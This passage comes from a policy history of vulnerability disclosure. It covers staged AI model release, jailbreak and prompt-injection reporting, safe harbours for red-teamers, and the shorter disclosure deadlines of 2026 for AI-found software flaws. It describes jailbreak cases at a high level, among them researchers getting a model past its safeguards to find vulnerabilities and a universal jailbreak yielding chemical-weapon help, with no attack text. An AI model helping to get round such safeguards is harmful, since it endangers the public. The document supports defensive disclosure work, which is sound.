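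The assumption about who the defenders are also holds only in some cases. Shevlane and Dafoe had in mind large platforms that can do their own research. Commey considers small defenders, who may have to wait longer for a substitute model than a criminal group that can steal one or buy access through a middleman. In Commey's main example, capable attackers need 1.05 years on average to get a substitute, and defenders need 1.43. After a year, releasing the model would then add 39% of its full usefulness for those attackers and 50% for the defenders. These rates are assumptions, not measurements. Unskilled attackers, who have hardly any other source, would gain nearly 100%, so release could still be the worse choice.

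The biggest change is in what AI can attack. Language models can now find software vulnerabilities, and vendors can patch those, which is why some companies gave such models to selected defenders first in 2026. Commey compares this arrangement to coordinated disclosure. The defenders' protection takes the place of the patch, and the danger of rediscovery becomes the danger that attackers obtain a similar model. If defenders put protection in place at a rate of μ per year and the model becomes public after τ years, the chance that they finish before attackers have the model is

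μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

With Commey's rate for capable attackers and a nine-month wait, the chance is 79% if defenders need three months on average and 39% if they need a year. Defenders had almost nothing to put in place for GPT-2, so μ was close to zero and a longer wait would hardly have helped.

### Publication norms

In October 2019, shortly before the final release, the law professor Rebecca Crootof called on the field to agree on when to limit publication, in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (2019). Few of the many new codes of AI ethics mentioned limiting publication. Crootof credited OpenAI with starting the discussion but wanted researchers to consider more than deliberate misuse. The article's list of factors includes accidents, who would be harmed, how long the harm would last, whether victims could trace it and get compensation,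 and what the world would lose if the work stayed private.

Crootof also discussed the "pretext problem", that a lab may exaggerate a danger to protect its business. Crootof proposed that labs describe what a system can do and why they are withholding it, so that outsiders can criticise weak excuses. This is a weaker check than the one on software vendors, because someone who finds a flaw can publish it if they doubt the vendor's reasons for delay, whereas outsiders have no model to publish unless someone can rebuild it.

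It was also unclear who should make the decision. *The tension between openness and prudence in AI research* (2019) pointed out that computer security and biotechnology already had procedures and institutions for making such decisions. In *Why We Released Grover* (2019), Rowan Zellers of the Grover team suggested that reviewers could study the code of a smaller model and vote on whether to release the large one.

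Partnership on AI tried to turn such ideas into practical advice. It held a discussion with OpenAI in March 2019, began a project on publication norms that summer, and eventually issued a white paper with six recommendations for researchers, research managers, and conferences and journals. The paper's release options go well beyond OpenAI's stages. A lab can announce a release date in advance, as someone who finds a vulnerability does with a disclosure deadline, or wait until something happens, such as another group preparing to publish. It can also set a date for reconsidering the decision.

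Partnership on AI also addressed an old problem, that researchers who delay publication may lose credit to someone who doesn't. They could publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the paper that reveals nothing about its contents. When the paper comes out, anyone can compute the code again and confirm that the paper existed when the hash was published. Christey and Wysopal had offered finders only the right to announce that they were already working with the vendor.

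NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, began asking authors to discuss the possible harms of their work, and in 2020 it rejected four papers on ethical grounds after consulting ethics advisers. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine learning researchers, found that those who knew more about AI safety or gave it higher priority were more likely to favour review before publication. A company can avoid conference review by releasing a model without submitting a paper.

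OpenAI had picked its own partners for GPT-2 and negotiated a contract with each. Outside testers in that position may fear losing access if they report something embarrassing. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) therefore suggested that a neutral "staged release board" should decide who gets a model early.

Meanwhile companies avoided much of the argument by keeping their models on their own servers and selling access. OpenAI did this in 2020 with GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, in an arrangement much like the central access that the 2018 report had described. The company could watch for misuse and cut off customers, which it could not do once it had given a copy away. Because the cautious choice also brought in revenue, outsiders found it harder to tell whether caution or profit had motivated it.

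Neither Crootof's call nor the white paper led to a rule for releasing models as definite as CERT/CC's 45 days. AI researchers did adopt deadlines for disclosing flaws in other people's systems, a problem closer to the one in computer security. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025), a guide for language technology researchers, tells them to contact the affected parties 60 to 90 days before publishing. For open-weight models, it asks only that they make a best effort to reach the developer or the site that hosts the files.

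## 2021 to 2026: reporting flaws in AI systems

People who test AI models already in use have followed the security precedent more closely than anyone who released a model. They find a weakness, tell the developer and publish later. Shevlane and Dafoe had worried about misuse that no vendor could repair. In these cases the developer is the vendor, but it can often repair only part of the flaw.

### Why a model is harder to fix than a program

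Suppose the makers of Tallybox add an assistant that writes to customers about their orders. The assistant runs on a language model they rent from an AI company. Mara finds that certain wording makes it write threatening letters, although the Tallybox makers have told it not to. Such wording is called a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent.

Her buffer overflow came from a missing length check, and a programmer could find the line where the check belonged. No line of code makes the assistant threaten people, because its behaviour comes from numbers that training adjusted to fit a huge amount of text. The overflow also worked every time, whereas the jailbreak might work in 30 tries out of 100. The AI company might reduce that to two with more training, but the assistant might then refuse to write an ordinary payment reminder. The jailbreak's wording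 may also work on other companies' models.

*Securing AI* (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022) describes some drawbacks of partial fixes. Image classifiers, programs that identify what is in a picture, are easy to fool with subtle changes to the image. In a competition to correct this, the winning entry's accuracy fell from 79% to 62%, nearly doubling its mistakes, and it needed extra training on more than a billion images. Doctored pictures still fooled it more than half the time. OpenAI once left a bug in GPT-3 unfixed because retraining the model would have cost an estimated $4.6 million. A defence against one attacker can also help another. For example, training a classifier to spot hidden tanks may make it easier to trick into seeing tanks that aren't there.

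Lohn and Hoffman argued that when the vendor can't fix a flaw, finders should put more effort into informing users, who have to decide whether to rely on the system and can add protections such as a second sensor. They compared these users to organisations that keep running software its vendor no longer supports. The British government does not disclose flaws it finds in unsupported or "vulnerable-by-design" software, reasoning that fixing one flaw in it does no good. The same reasoning could leave many people unaware of the risks they take if it were applied to machine learning.

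They also wanted finders to provide working exploits more often. They expected many models to be customised for each user, so a security team could not tell from a version number whether its own copy was vulnerable and would have to try the attack. They thought providing exploits was fairly safe because attacks on machine learning were unreliable outside the laboratory. For example, a pattern painted on a missile launcher to hide it from a classifier fails if the classifier recognises the launcher in a single video frame.

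That advice is now less sound for language models. Millions of people may use the same model, and some jailbreaks are now reliable and broad. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, cite research by one of them that combined simple public techniques and found at least tens of universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of harmful requests, in two of four leading models. Publishing one of these before the developer has blocked it would help attackers much more than Lohn and Hoffman expected.

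Some fixes have also come faster than expected. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. The US government learned of their report and imposed export controls on 12 June. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone. By 30 June, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, which blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also stopped more harmless requests during routine programming.

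An attacker who can keep trying may still get past a classifier that blocks 99% of attempts. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 100 would succeed is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. In practice the attempts are probably not independent, a company can suspend an account that keeps triggering the classifier, and Anthropic says that what still gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. A company can also add a classifier for all its users at once, which avoids the patch gap. It could not do this for an open-weight model, because anyone running their own copy can leave the classifier out.

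### Deciding what counts as a flaw

Everyone expects a model to make some mistakes, so the maker of a spam filter learns little from a report that the filter missed one message, but a great deal from a method that gets any message past it. Cattell and Ghosh (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure for AI*, argued that the existing disclosure system was poorly suited to distinguishing between the two. They found only two entries in the CVE list for vulnerabilities in machine learning systems. CERT/CC issued a notice about a method of getting past the security company Cylance's malware detector, but the method received no CVE number.

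Under their proposal, coordinated flaw disclosure, the vendor first publishes a model card, a document describing the model and what it is for. The card covers the whole product, including any filters around the model, and has two parts that matter here:

- **Intent** is what the system should do and how well. A malware detector's card might promise that it wrongly flags one harmless file in 1,000 and misses one malicious file in ten.
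- **Scope** excludes known weaknesses that the vendor can't or won't fix within the next year.

A finder then submits example inputs along with the outputs the system should not have produced. The vendor checks that the examples support the claim and that the flaw is within the scope and conflicts with the intent. If the vendor rejects the report, the finder can appeal to an independent panel. The vendor keeps the examples from accepted reports and reruns them automatically to check whether the flaw returns in later versions of the model.

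The panel is needed because examples can mislead. Suppose a finder submits 50 malicious files that the detector missed. If the finder tried 100 files, the detector missed half of them, five times the promised rate. If the finder tried 10,000, the detector missed 0.5%, far below the promised rate. A reader of Bugtraq could settle an argument about an exploit by running it, but the vendor may be the only one with the data needed to settle this kind of dispute, and some of that data may be confidential. The panel could review it in private.

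The weak point is that the vendor writes the model card, so the vendor can list an embarrassing flaw as out of scope or promise so little that hardly anything counts as a violation. Cattell and Ghosh give the example of a model that the French company Mistral meant others to build on, whose card was too sparse for their process. They also acknowledge that many models have no public card and that existing cards follow no standard.

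A finder can set a narrower rule without waiting for vendors. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives developers advance notice of what it calls security vulnerabilities. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, a flaw qualifies only if it is reproducible, is widely agreed to be undesirable, could soon be used by attackers to do concrete harm, and has a specific, feasible fix. Universal jailbreaks can qualify, but most problems with a model's behaviour belong to a separate category. Requiring a feasible fix makes sense for an embargo, since a developer who can't repair the flaw has little use for the extra time.

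### What 264 vendors accept

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined which flaws vendors accept reports about. They searched for the disclosure policies of 264 companies from the research firm Gartner's lists of AI products and found 168 documents, some containing only a contact address. They classified the documents' statements about AI and used archived copies to trace changes back to 2018.

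Ninety-six of the companies (36%) had no apparent way to report a vulnerability, and only 48 (18%) mentioned flaws specific to AI. Among companies that make the underlying models, 48% mentioned AI flaws and only 8% lacked a reporting channel. In December 2018, Tripadvisor's policy became the first to mention AI, which it excluded. Policy changes were rare until 2023, but at least twenty companies made them in 2024.

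The study's other percentages are shares of the times a policy mentioned a kind of flaw, not of the 264 companies.

| Kind of flaw | Mentions | In scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of the AI system's security, such as access to another customer's data | 32 | 29 | 91% |
| Model extraction: copying a model by questioning it | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Prompt injection: instructions planted in text that the model reads | 14 | 10 | 71% |
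| Harmful or insecure output | 22 | 10 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 11 | 3 | 27% |
| Hallucination: false statements presented as fact | 7 | 1 | 14% |

The study's introduction gives 17% for hallucination, but one in seven is 14%. Ten policies, from fewer than 4% of the companies, accept reports of prompt injection, and three, from about 1%, accept reports of jailbreaks. A company may still fix a flaw that its policy doesn't cover. For example, the company behind the programming tool Cursor has repaired a prompt injection flaw, although its policy doesn't mention AI.

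Vendors gave reasons for turning reports away. Google said that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing all jailbreaks may be infeasible. OpenAI wrote that flaws in a model "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". These descriptions of the technical problem are fair, but they don't explain why a company would reject reports of a jailbreak it could partly block.

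The vendor's own losses may explain part of the pattern. A leak of customer data or a copied model harms the vendor directly, whereas much of the harm from false or abusive text falls on other people. The economists' model would predict that vendors put less effort into addressing that kind of harm. About 41% of some 320 publicly recorded incidents at these companies involved discrimination, toxic content or misinformation, but only 5% of the vendors accept reports of such problems. The incident records come largely from news reports, so they probably overstate the share of newsworthy problems.

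### Permission to test

Mara could test her own copy of Tallybox at home, but someone testing a model such as ChatGPT has to use the company's computers through an account that the company can close. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) examined the policies of seven AI companies and found that their terms of service generally prohibited the behaviour a safety tester has to try to produce. They knew of four of these companies that had suspended accounts during public-interest research: OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and the image-generation company Midjourney. An artist investigating whether Midjourney copied existing images repeatedly lost access without warning or explanation.

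Several companies already had a safe harbour like those software vendors offer, but most covered only traditional security flaws, such as getting into someone else's account. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the right to decide alone whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues asked companies to offer a legal safe harbour, promising not to sue people who followed their rules for testing. They also asked for a technical safe harbour, under which companies would try not to suspend these people's accounts and would reinstate any suspended by mistake.

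In return, researchers would avoid harming users, report their findings promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. However, an attacker can send the same requests and claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or non-profit organisations could vet researchers in advance and take responsibility for their use of the model. A company unwilling to delegate vetting could instead offer a transparent appeal after a suspension. Neither promise would protect researchers from criminal law, and some countries make it a crime to generate certain images even as a test.

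OpenAI read an early draft of this proposal and extended its safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and academic work on model safety, though the limits of the safe harbour remained unclear. In the study of 264 vendors, 67% of the policies that mentioned AI had a safe harbour clause, compared with 18% of those that did not. Such a clause may still exclude jailbreaks, and in August 2026 Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that testers could not be sure they were protected.

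### One flaw and many companies

Permission from one company does not help a finder whose jailbreak works on five companies' models. CERT/CC had faced this problem when it issued its notice about classifiers and could not work out whom to tell. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) described a proposal by 34 researchers for dealing with it. Finders would fill in a standard report naming the system they tested and stating how to reproduce the flaw, which policy it violates and how often the bad output appears. Developers would run programmes to receive reports of both safety and security flaws. A new coordination centre would pass each report to everyone affected and set its publication date.

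The centre would do for AI roughly what CERT/CC does for software, but it would often have more parties to notify, such as the model's developer, the sites that distribute it and companies like Tallybox's that have built it into a product. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes a way to sort the reports, in which developers and government agencies subscribe to labels for particular models or kinds of harm.

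In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) turned part of the proposal into software. They first compared 12 existing reporting systems. One form had seven fields and another had 53, and only three systems let people report anonymously. Developers said they needed to know the exact version of a model and how the finder had accessed it, but most forms asked only for the model's name. Only two asked whether the finder had published the flaw or was about to, which a developer needs to know to decide how urgently to act.

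*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) announced the release of FLARE-AI on 1 July 2026. FLARE-AI has six required questions and can send one report to many recipients, though at release it was at the demonstration stage and delivered reports to only a few organisations. Each additional recipient is another place from which an unrepaired flaw could leak. FLARE-AI itself keeps no copy of a report by default, which limits what a thief could steal from it.

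Contracts can also prevent a finder from warning a second company. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. OpenAI and Anthropic both paid bounties for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but finders had to be accepted into the programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement prohibited finders from revealing even repaired flaws without the company's consent. It was unclear whether a finder could tell another developer whose model had the same flaw.

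After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic opened a different kind of channel for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It pays nothing, but anyone can use it without signing an agreement. People who report a jailbreak can also tell other affected companies, and can publish once they have agreed on the timing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, since they see no reason to think cyberattacks are the more serious risk. The timing supports their explanation, but a single case is weak evidence.

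### Warnings between developers

Developers can also warn each other without waiting for an outsider to contact them all. In March 2025 the member firms of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The forum's executive director listed its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026). SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers of leading open-weight models are not on that list.

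According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026, its member firms had shared collections of jailbreaks, which had helped them improve their safeguards. The forum planned to try sharing with other AI companies. It gave no count of warnings or repairs, so outsiders can't tell how well the arrangement works. In their survey of reporting systems, Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers passed outsiders' reports to competitors. This doesn't contradict the forum's account, since its exchanges are confidential, but someone who reports a flaw to one member can't count on the report reaching the others.

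A company that receives a warning also has to decide how urgent it is. After the Fable 5 episode, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating the severity of cyber jailbreaks, which it had been developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The rating depends on how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many different tasks it works for, how much effort an attack takes and how easily an attacker could learn the technique. Levels run from 0 to 4, each meant to be several times as serious as the one before.

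A jailbreak's score can change even if the model doesn't. A jailbreak that made a model reveal the Log4j flaw in December 2021, before other tools could find it, would have been serious. The same result today would score zero, because every scanner detects the flaw. Anthropic's tests of the Amazon finding raised the same issue, because several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a rating system modelled on the one for software flaws. A common scale would make it harder for a developer to play down a report, provided someone else can check the score.

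### What happened when finders gave notice

In late 2023, outside researchers found that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 could be made to reveal fragments of its training data, including people's names, telephone numbers and email addresses. According to OAIMA's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws* (2025), they told OpenAI and worked with the company to make sure it fixed the flaw before they published. This is coordinated disclosure much as Mara practised it. It helped that the flaw leaked personal data, which a company has obvious reasons to stop, and that one vendor controlled the model.

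Other finders had less success. Piao and colleagues describe how a team led by Boucher warned several companies about a weakness shared by their language systems. The team received little response, and most of the companies did not fix the weakness at the time. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper received only an automatic reply after reporting a universal jailbreak to the safety address xAI had given for such problems. The report included screenshots showing that the model would help with a chemical weapon.

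Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that some companies avoid acknowledging reports because a record of a known danger could be used against them in court. This is hard to verify, and an understaffed safety team might also leave reports unacknowledged. When SCO delayed in 1994, 8LGM could respond by announcing that it would publish. Barton-Cooper could tell the public that xAI had not replied, but could not safely publish the jailbreak, since anyone with access to the model might have used it before xAI blocked it.

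## 2025 to 2026: AI-found vulnerabilities and shorter deadlines

By 2026 AI models were finding large numbers of flaws in ordinary software, which put pressure on the older practice of telling the vendor and waiting 90 days before publishing. On CyberGym, an academic test, language models found under 20% of the vulnerabilities at the beginning of 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). In November 2026 Google's Project Zero and Anthropic announced, three days apart, that they would cut their deadlines to as little as 30 days.

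Under its old rule, Project Zero gave the vendor 90 days to write a patch and users another 30 to install it before publishing the details. The 90 days made sense if nobody else was likely to find the flaw in the meantime, and the other 30 if attackers needed time to work it out from the patch.

### A second report after nine hours

Around the start of May 2026, a Linux flaw called Copy Fail became public before Linux distributions, the packaged versions that most people install, had patches ready. In *How the CopyFail disclosure went sideways*, Wilson (2026) discussed the reasons with two researchers from the security firm Theori. Hyunwoo Kim immediately saw that the fixes were incomplete and shared a further patch the same day.

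jefftk (2026), in *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures*, describes what happened next. Kim followed the custom among Linux networking developers, which is to correct the code in public without comment and explain the danger only to a closed list of security engineers. Anyone could see the new code, but only the people on the list were supposed to know that it closed a serious hole, and they had agreed to keep quiet for a few days. Someone else noticed the change, realised what it was for and said so publicly, which ended the embargo. Kuan-Ting Chen had also found the flaw independently and reported it nine hours after Kim.

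Nine hours is probably not typical. Copy Fail had just prompted people to look at related code, and second discoveries came in clusters long before AI was good at finding vulnerabilities. Jefftk doesn't say whether Kim or Chen used AI. But jefftk's explanation, that many AI-assisted groups now scan the same software, is plausible, and there are other signs of it. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 18 flaws found by Anthropic's models that maintainers had already patched before Anthropic reported them.

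The current rate of rediscovery is harder to establish. Anthropic says it sees more rediscovery as models improve, but gives no rate. Its public ledger of findings listed 2 duplicates in September 2026 and 1,654 in early November, out of 7,349 entries. That would be a rediscovery rate of 23%, well above the 12.7% that Herr and colleagues measured in 2017. However, Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional large batches, so the jump is weak evidence of when the rediscoveries happened. Some of the duplicates may also be flaws that Claude found twice. Herr and colleagues had to remove similar duplicates from Chrome's records. Nobody has published data that would give a yearly rate for the earlier formula.

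On the second assumption, Strickland pointed out in 1994 that a skilled hacker could work out a flaw from its patch. With AI, it takes little effort to try this on every change to a program. Jefftk gave three models the public identifier of Kim's change, and all three identified it as a security fix. When given only the altered lines, Gemini classed the change as certainly a security fix, ChatGPT as probably one and Claude as probably not one. Jefftk ran each test once and included no harmless changes, so the results don't show how many false alarms an attacker would have to check.

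### The November rules

Silvanovich (2026) announced Project Zero's new rule in *Policy and Disclosure* on 13 November. The team now publishes a flaw a fixed number of days after reporting it, regardless of whether or when the vendor patches it. Anthropic published *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) on 16 November.

| | Project Zero | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
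| Deadline before the change | 90 days | 90 days |
| New deadline | 90 days now, 60 from 2 February 2027, 30 from 3 January 2028 | For reports from 1 January 2027: 30 days for high and critical severity, 45 for the rest |
| Extension | None, where a vendor could previously get 14 days | 14 days on request, if the vendor is making progress |
| Wait between patch and full details | None as such, previously 30 days | 30 days, previously 45 |
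| Flaws that attackers are already using | 7 days | 7 days, with 7 more if the maintainer asks while working on a fix |

Project Zero may still allow more time in rare cases such as Spectre and Meltdown. Anthropic will negotiate a disclosure date for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, and for flaws that require a change to an internet standard. It will now try to bring in an outside coordinator after a maintainer has been silent for 15 days, instead of 30.

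Anthropic also holds unpublished reports of serious flaws that are already past its old 90-day deadline, and it is giving those maintainers another 30 days. Zorz (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that these flaws have outlasted a deadline three times as long as the new one. That suggests Anthropic had not been enforcing the 90-day deadline strictly, and a maintainer might reasonably wonder how strictly it will enforce the 30-day one.

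Mara reported Tallybox's flaw on Day 2, and the patch came out on Day 50. Under Project Zero's old rule, the details would have appeared on Day 80. Under the rule now in force, they would appear on Day 92, so the first step of the new policy gives customers of a fairly quick vendor more time. Under the 60-day version they would appear on Day 62, and under the 30-day version on Day 32, more than two weeks before the patch. Anthropic would also publish on Day 32, or on Day 46 with the extension.

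Missing a deadline can cause a lot of harm. If the details come out on Day 32 but the patch isn't ready until Day 50, all forty groups have 18 days to attack, or 720 attacker-days. If the vendor hurries and releases the patch on Day 32, it saves only 18*k* attacker-days, because only the *k* groups that already knew about the flaw lose those days. Across many such vendors, the shorter deadline reduces harm only if the share that miss it is smaller than *k*/40, the share of attackers who already know. If *k* is 8, more than four in five vendors must meet the deadline. AI strengthens the case for a short deadline by raising *k*, but the case still depends on vendors getting faster, and the average repair in Project Zero's 2021 reports took 52 days.

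### Different reasons for the same number

Silvanovich and Anthropic agree about rediscovery but disagree about whether to withhold details after a patch. Silvanovich treats the time between a patch and an attack as zero, which she calls a reasonable though imperfect model. On that model, withholding details after a patch is pointless and may give users "a false sense of secrecy". Anthropic waits 30 days so that users can install the patch before detailed attack instructions appear. If Silvanovich is right, the wait mainly protects users from attackers too unskilled to get a model to read the patch, and there may be fewer such attackers each year.

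Anthropic puts more weight on repair in its own account of what changed. It argues that the old policies were based on how fast people could produce fixes, whereas models can now help write them. In the Tallybox repair, though, writing the length check was quick, while the searching and testing took weeks. Models can help with that work too, but someone still has to decide that the patch is safe to ship.

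Project Zero also had a practical reason for using a fixed date. The team now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and it had to argue with vendors about whether each one counted as resolved. A fixed date removes that argument, and a computer can apply it.

They disagree most plainly about severity. Silvanovich argues that severity should not affect the deadline, because it changes how much damage attackers can do with a flaw but not how likely they are to find it. But in the economists' model of deadlines, if customers lose more with each day of exposure, it is worth paying programmers to finish sooner. This favours Anthropic's two deadlines, at least for a finder whose reports range from trivial to critical. Project Zero reports only flaws with a substantial impact, so it loses little by giving them all the same deadline.

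Anthropic's version has a weakness that Project Zero's avoids, because a maintainer can get 15 more days by rating a flaw medium instead of high. According to Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the company generally accepts the maintainer's view when the two disagree about severity. By Garrity's count, Claude rated 91.5% of the flaws that both had assessed as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

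Project Zero asked the vendors it reports to most often for their views, and Silvanovich summarises three objections. An immediate change could expose users while vendors were still improving their repair process. Vendors might fix the flaws with the shortest deadlines before worse ones reported by others. And a vendor that had no chance of meeting the deadline might stop trying. The gradual schedule doesn't answer the second objection, but it partly answers the first and third, since vendors have more than a year before the 30-day rule takes effect. The maintainers who receive Anthropic's reports got about six weeks' notice.

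### Reports arrive faster than repairs

More than 100,000 vulnerabilities had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). Maintainers spend time on each one, and also on reports that turn out to be wrong.

Anthropic's public figures give the best view of this from the finder's side. The May figures come from an update that Coopersmith (2026) passed on to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and the November figures come from Anthropic's own dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

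| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Open-source projects | 281 | 680 |
| Patched, to Anthropic's knowledge | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between the two dates, maintainers received six to seven new reports for every flaw they patched. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic in the spring to slow down. The share of reports with patches should rise, since many are recent. The reports include 3,225 that no outside security firm checked before they went out, so some describe flaws that don't exist.

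A lower figure got more attention. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reported that Anthropic's ledger marked only 217 flaws as fixed. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reported that maintainers had been told of 4,866 more. VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity called the record "a staggering failure" and noted that the ledger had gained only 15 fixes since September.

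KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compared this with the dashboard and found that the 217 include only flaws marked "fixed" in the ledger, while the 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have released a repair. The dashboard's count of patches had risen by 208 from 421 in September, while the ledger's had risen by 15. Anthropic's record-keeping probably lagged behind the repairs. KIberblick also pointed out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ended its review with an advertisement. But even 629 patches cover only about an eighth of the reports, and Garrity's complaint about the load on maintainers doesn't depend on which figure is right.

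The dashboard also shows a delay that no disclosure deadline covers, because a deadline starts only when the vendor receives the report. Claude had found 37,966 candidate flaws by November. Outside firms had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, but only 1,862 of the flaws that went through this process had been reported to a maintainer. Some of the others may be duplicates, but Anthropic says it has confirmed many flaws that it has not had the capacity to report. If other people's models are likely to find the same flaws, users of the affected software are at risk before the vendor knows there is anything to fix.

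Anthropic launched OSS Scanner in October to get around the shortage of human reviewers. Open-source projects can ask for free scans and receive the results directly. By then Anthropic had also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for all findings. Reports go out sooner this way because maintainers do the checking. Anthropic's new deadlines don't apply to findings that no person has reviewed, and Zorz noted that the company did not say which deadline applies to them.

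Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a free data-transfer tool that many other programs use. By early November he had received 45 reports from Anthropic, of which curl had published 34. The project judged 19 of those 34 not to be vulnerabilities, though Stenberg still had to read them, and six to be of low severity. The other nine were still pending. The 94.2% accuracy rate on Anthropic's dashboard is not comparable with these results, because it covers only findings that outside firms had reviewed, and it counts real bugs that someone had already reported or that the maintainer won't fix.

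Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, which ends the embargo for those flaws. The project cited an "avalanche" of reports from all sources. Handling a report in secret takes extra work, which may not be worthwhile for a minor flaw that others may well find soon.

### The PHP flaws

In 2026 the security firm Calif used OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw in PHP, an open-source programming language that a large share of websites run on. Another firm, Wiz, independently found the same flaw and a second one. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes the two-month response, which OpenAI says it led. PHP's maintainers were in charge of the fixes and the release, while companies such as Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, prepared defences before the announcement on 21 October.

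OpenAI then proposed a procedure for flaws that affect many products at once, which Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, sets out in five stages:

1. Maintainers and researchers confirm the flaw and write a fix, and use AI models to look for ways around it.
2. Selected organisations get early notice. A hosting company might test a temporary defence, or a distributor might adapt the fix to an older version.
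3. The group informs governments. For PHP it brought in CISA, two White House bodies (the national cyber director's office and the new Super Intelligence Force) and agencies abroad.
4. Once the plans are settled, the maintainers tell more distributors and operators.
5. After the patch is out, the group publishes guidance and helps people install it.

An organisation's chance of early notice depends on how many others it protects, how much time it needs to prepare and whether it can keep the information secret. Some organisations get only signs of an attack to look for in their logs, while others get a working exploit. Levy called a similar arrangement "an information cartel" in 2001. OpenAI's version has published criteria and leaves the final choice to the maintainers, who don't sell early warnings, but a small hosting company that nobody thinks to invite still gets no early notice.

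The PHP case supports both sides of the argument about deadlines. An attacker with a model similar to the one Wiz used could have found the flaws too, which is a reason for a short deadline. But the response took about two months, so under a strict 30-day rule the flaws would have become public halfway through. OpenAI has not decided how long the embargo should last and is asking maintainers. It is also asking whether governments or operators should ever use a vulnerability to break into and patch systems that they own but can no longer log in to.

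Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, was less impressed with the response than OpenAI was, and wrote that the community had "stumbled across the finish line". Five days after the announcement, Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux to businesses, criticized the general direction. Fox (2026), in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, argued that AI's speed at finding flaws and writing exploits "cannot trump" the need for a process run by people and based on trust.

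Red Hat probably doesn't object to short embargoes as such, since its own policy prefers them to last less than 45 days. A distributor depends on other people's discretion more than most vendors do. It has to adapt a fix to several older versions that its customers still run, and it can start before publication only if the finder and the original maintainers tell it in time. With Copy Fail, distributions were not ready when the exploit came out. Automatic publication on a fixed day makes the date predictable, but it doesn't ensure that anyone tells distributors beforehand.

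### Claude Mythos Preview and the head start

Anthropic applied the idea of early notice to a model, Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious flaws. It announced the model on 7 April 2026 and gave access only to members of Project Glasswing. Davison's *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (2026) puts the first group at about 50 partners. Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Nvidia joined, according to 量子位's *Claude狂挖3.8万个漏洞，竟然管挖不管埋？* (2026), and Anthropic offered $100 million in free use of its models and $4 million in donations to open-source security.

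The first partners had the model largely to themselves for about two months. Anthropic widened the group around the start of June, and one expansion added 150 organisations. Todd reported in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that in October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its program for verified security professionals and set up three levels of access. Selected defenders therefore had about six months before this more general system replaced the original project.

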